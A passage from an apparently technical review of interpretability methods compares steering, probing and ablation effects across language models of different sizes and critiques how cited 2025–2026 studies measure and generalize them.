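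They then used relative strengths and chose the layer and strength for each model on separate concepts. They measured how much steering favored words for the target concept over words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. The effects in the five models, in order of increasing model size, were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The estimated trend was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. This interval is probably too narrow, because it reflects variation among concepts but not among separately trained models.

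The false trend depended on the combination of raw units, a fixed layer and strength, and a score based only on the probability of the first token. When the researchers kept the raw units and the fixed layer but used the comparison with control words, they found no significant trend.

Vectors of equal relative length can still disturb two models by different amounts, as Wu, Zhao and Chen acknowledge. One alternative is to match the side effects of steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* did this within each model by choosing random directions that changed the output on unrelated prompts as much as the concept direction did, measured by KL divergence. The same measure could be used to set the steering strength in different models. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers between pleasant and unpleasant content, generally uses the greatest strength at which at least 75% of a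 model's texts remain coherent and the texts shift in the intended direction. Both approaches steer a model more strongly if it tolerates steering better, so a larger effect may reflect that tolerance rather than greater use of the concept.

### Different numbers of layers

Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through a 32-layer model but less than a third of the way through an 80-layer one, so researchers often compare layers at the same relative depth. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* steered seven models at 75% depth, which meant layer 12 in the smallest and layer 60 in the largest.

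Two models don't necessarily perform the same computation at the same relative depth, and small differences in depth can change the measured effect. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steered models toward "correct" while they judged whether an answer was correct. When the models had to reply B for "correct" and A for "incorrect", steering by one standard deviation raised the log odds of "correct" by 0.49 at half depth and 0.46 at three quarters, but lowered them by 0.16 at nine tenths. If one model finishes a computation slightly earlier than another, comparing them at equal depth could even give the wrong sign for the difference between their effects.

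Choosing each model's best layer on separate data avoids this but requires many more runs. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that all five Qwen3 models did best at about 80% depth. When they had earlier used a hand-picked depth of two thirds, the share of concepts that passed their tests ranged from 25% to 88% across models.

Researchers can compare the intervention strength each model needs for the same change in behavior, which is especially useful when the effect levels off at high strengths. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models toward calling a different software tool. In the instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, half of the attempts succeeded at strengths between 0.50 and 0.61. Most smaller models needed higher strengths. These figures are rough because they come from 20 test pairs at each of a few strengths.

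Some models have no such dose. Gemma 3 270M did not switch tools at any strength tested, and some models without instruction tuning lost accuracy when steered harder. A low dose is also ambiguous, because the model may rely heavily on the concept or may just have been nearly undecided before steering.

### Directions of unequal quality

To steer or ablate a concept, researchers need a direction for it in each model, and they may find a better direction in one model than in another. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) compared two kinds of direction for steering toward categories of diagnosis, using the same models, layers and doses. Directions built from SAE features had a larger effect than differences of means in every comparison. The paper's explanation is that a difference of means includes components that only correlate with the category, so part of the dose has no effect.

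Using the same method in every model doesn't guarantee equally good directions. On the movie-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in six small models with the usual loss. The directions' effects at the readout ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect.

A standardized effect size divides the effect by a typical amount of variation, such as the standard deviation of the effects of random directions. This shows how clearly the effect stands out from those of random directions. However, standardized effects can differ between models even when the raw effects are the same. If steering raises wagers by 10 francs in both models, and random directions typically change them by 2 francs in A and 0.5 francs in B, the standardized effects are 5 and 20 because B is less sensitive to random changes.

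Standardizing doesn't remove the other problems. In the games of chance studied by Kocielnik and colleagues, the standardized effect on play rose from 37 to 108 as the dose increased, then fell to 82 as the models reached the limits of the game. Standardizing also doesn't fix a poor direction. Copying the whole state avoids the need for a direction, but it doesn't isolate the concept. A useful precaution from *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* is to report how many answers changed at all. If almost none did, the intervention may have been too weak to test anything.

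### Probe scores in 32 models

Probe accuracy is easier to compare across models than concept effects are, because researchers can score every probe on the same test. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied syntax in 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to see whether probe accuracy predicts which models are good at the corresponding task.

They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical links between the words of a sentence, such as the link from a subject to its verb. The score was the share of links that the probe recovered. For the task, they used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that each contain one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Then they fitted a line across the 32 models:

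BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (distances in the sentence tree) | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word (which word each word depends on) | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A β₁ of 0.133 means that a model with a probe score 10 points higher would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the three slopes is statistically significant, and the probe scores explain at most about 5% of the variation between models.

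Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Only anaphor agreement, as in "himself" or "herself", showed a significant relation, and only for two of the probes. They doubt that even this is meaningful, because a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning, which should be irrelevant to syntax, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms. For subject-verb agreement, where syntax should matter most, the slope of the structural probe was slightly negative and far from significant.

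They also tested individual sentences from four difficult sets. In three of the sets, the probe's success at finding the critical link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If the probe and the model each succeed half the time and their successes are unrelated, they will match 50% of the time.

The paper's conclusion that probing doesn't predict performance on the tests "at all" is too strong. With 32 models, the figures for the structural probe imply a 95% interval for β₁ of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so the data don't rule out a modest relation, such as a gain of 3 points on BLiMP for every 10 points of probe score. The result is still good evidence against using probe scores to rank models on syntax.

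Comparing models also can't show whether any of them use the syntax that the probes found. An intervention within a model could test this, but Agarwal and colleagues note that they did not intervene. Suppose probes recover 70%, 75% and 80% of the syntactic links in three models, which score 82%, 80% and 82% on BLiMP. The slope across the models is zero, but if removing the syntactic information lowered each model's score to 55%, all three would still depend on it heavily. Conversely, better-trained models might have both clearer syntactic representations and higher scores, which would produce a strong correlation even if no model used those representations.

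### Subtracting an effect from a probe score

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, propose combining both kinds of evidence in one number, the Representation–Intervention Gap:

RIG = π − ι

Here π is probe accuracy above chance and ι is the normalized effect of an intervention on a task. Both run from 0 to 1, so the index runs from −1 to 1. A high value is supposed to identify concepts that probes can read but interventions can't exploit.

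In the product review example, both probes were right 95% of the time on a two-way choice, which is 90% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, so π is 0.9. Deleting favorability removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, so ι is 0.33 and the index is 0.57. For tense, ι is zero and the index is 0.9. The index ranks the two concepts sensibly here only because their probe scores are equal, and when those scores are equal, the effects alone give the same ranking.

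The index can be misleading when the probe scores differ. A concept that is easy to read and has a large effect (π = 0.9, ι = 0.5) gets 0.4, the same as a concept that is hard to read and has no effect (π = 0.4, ι = 0).

Two quantities can both lie between 0 and 1 without being on a common scale. An extra 0.1 of π means that a probe classifies more examples correctly, while an extra 0.1 of ι could mean more changed answers or a larger share of the total effect. If an intervention produces 80% of the total effect but changes only 5% of the answers, a concept with π = 0.9 has an index of 0.1 when ι is the share of the total effect and 0.85 when ι is the share of answers changed. An index of zero therefore doesn't mean that a model uses all the information a probe can read. Some effects also fall outside the range, since intervening on a learned direction can produce more than the total effect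 and ablations can improve performance.

Hsieh and Lian's case study examines Yami, an endangered Austronesian language of Taiwan, in nine models. It doesn't measure either quantity as the formula defines it. Instead of training a probe, they compared how strongly neurons respond to different languages. In every model, the three languages most similar to Yami were Austronesian, but similarity to Yami also correlated strongly with having little training text. For the intervention, they fine-tuned the models to translate Yami. Within the MLP layers, they changed either only neurons chosen as language-specific or only the same number of random neurons.

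In the cleanest comparison, the chosen neurons scored 0.29 points higher than random neurons on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. In three other conditions, translation from Yami into Chinese scored zero with the chosen neurons in all nine models and with random neurons in most, so little could be compared. All versions also fine-tuned the attention layers, which could account for much of the improvement. The study shows no benefit from selecting neurons this way, but it doesn't rule out that the models use what they encode about Yami.

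Hsieh and Lian also suggest reporting probe accuracy and intervention effect as a pair, which keeps the information that subtraction loses and allows each number to stay in its own unit.

### Which claims carry over to another model

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which quantity a study estimates, and under which interventions, before asking whether the result generalizes. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. One common pattern was generalizing beyond the inputs the researchers had tested.

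They take the term transportability from causal inference for the question of when an effect measured in one setting holds in another. It depends on what differs between the settings and whether those differences influence the effect. If models A and B differ only in the scale of their logits, the share of the total effect carries over exactly. Two separately trained models differ in almost every weight, so researchers can't usually know in advance which differences matter. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question whether such criteria can predict where an edit will work, even for new prompts to the same model. Applying their distinctions to a second model gives roughly this division:

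| Claim based on model A | What it needs for model B |
|---|---|
| A concept can be readable without being used | Nothing more, since one example proves it |
| No linear probe can beat a constant guess when the class averages are equal | Only a check that B's class averages are equal |
| The concept is readable at this layer | A new probe |
| Removing the concept costs 20 points of accuracy | A new intervention, with a direction found in B |
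| Steering has no effect | A new experiment, with a check that the steering works |
| This circuit is the only one that produces the behavior | More than patching, which doesn't establish it even in A |

Repeating an experiment in many models can justify a broader claim, but some findings replicate more consistently than others. Wu, Zhao and Chen tested 17 models from five families and found that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of cities in all of them. They also ablated neurons that seemed specific to Chinese or to English. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they selected neurons by how active they were instead of by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, the result for English became significant in seven of the nine models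 they retested, while the result for Chinese no longer held in two.
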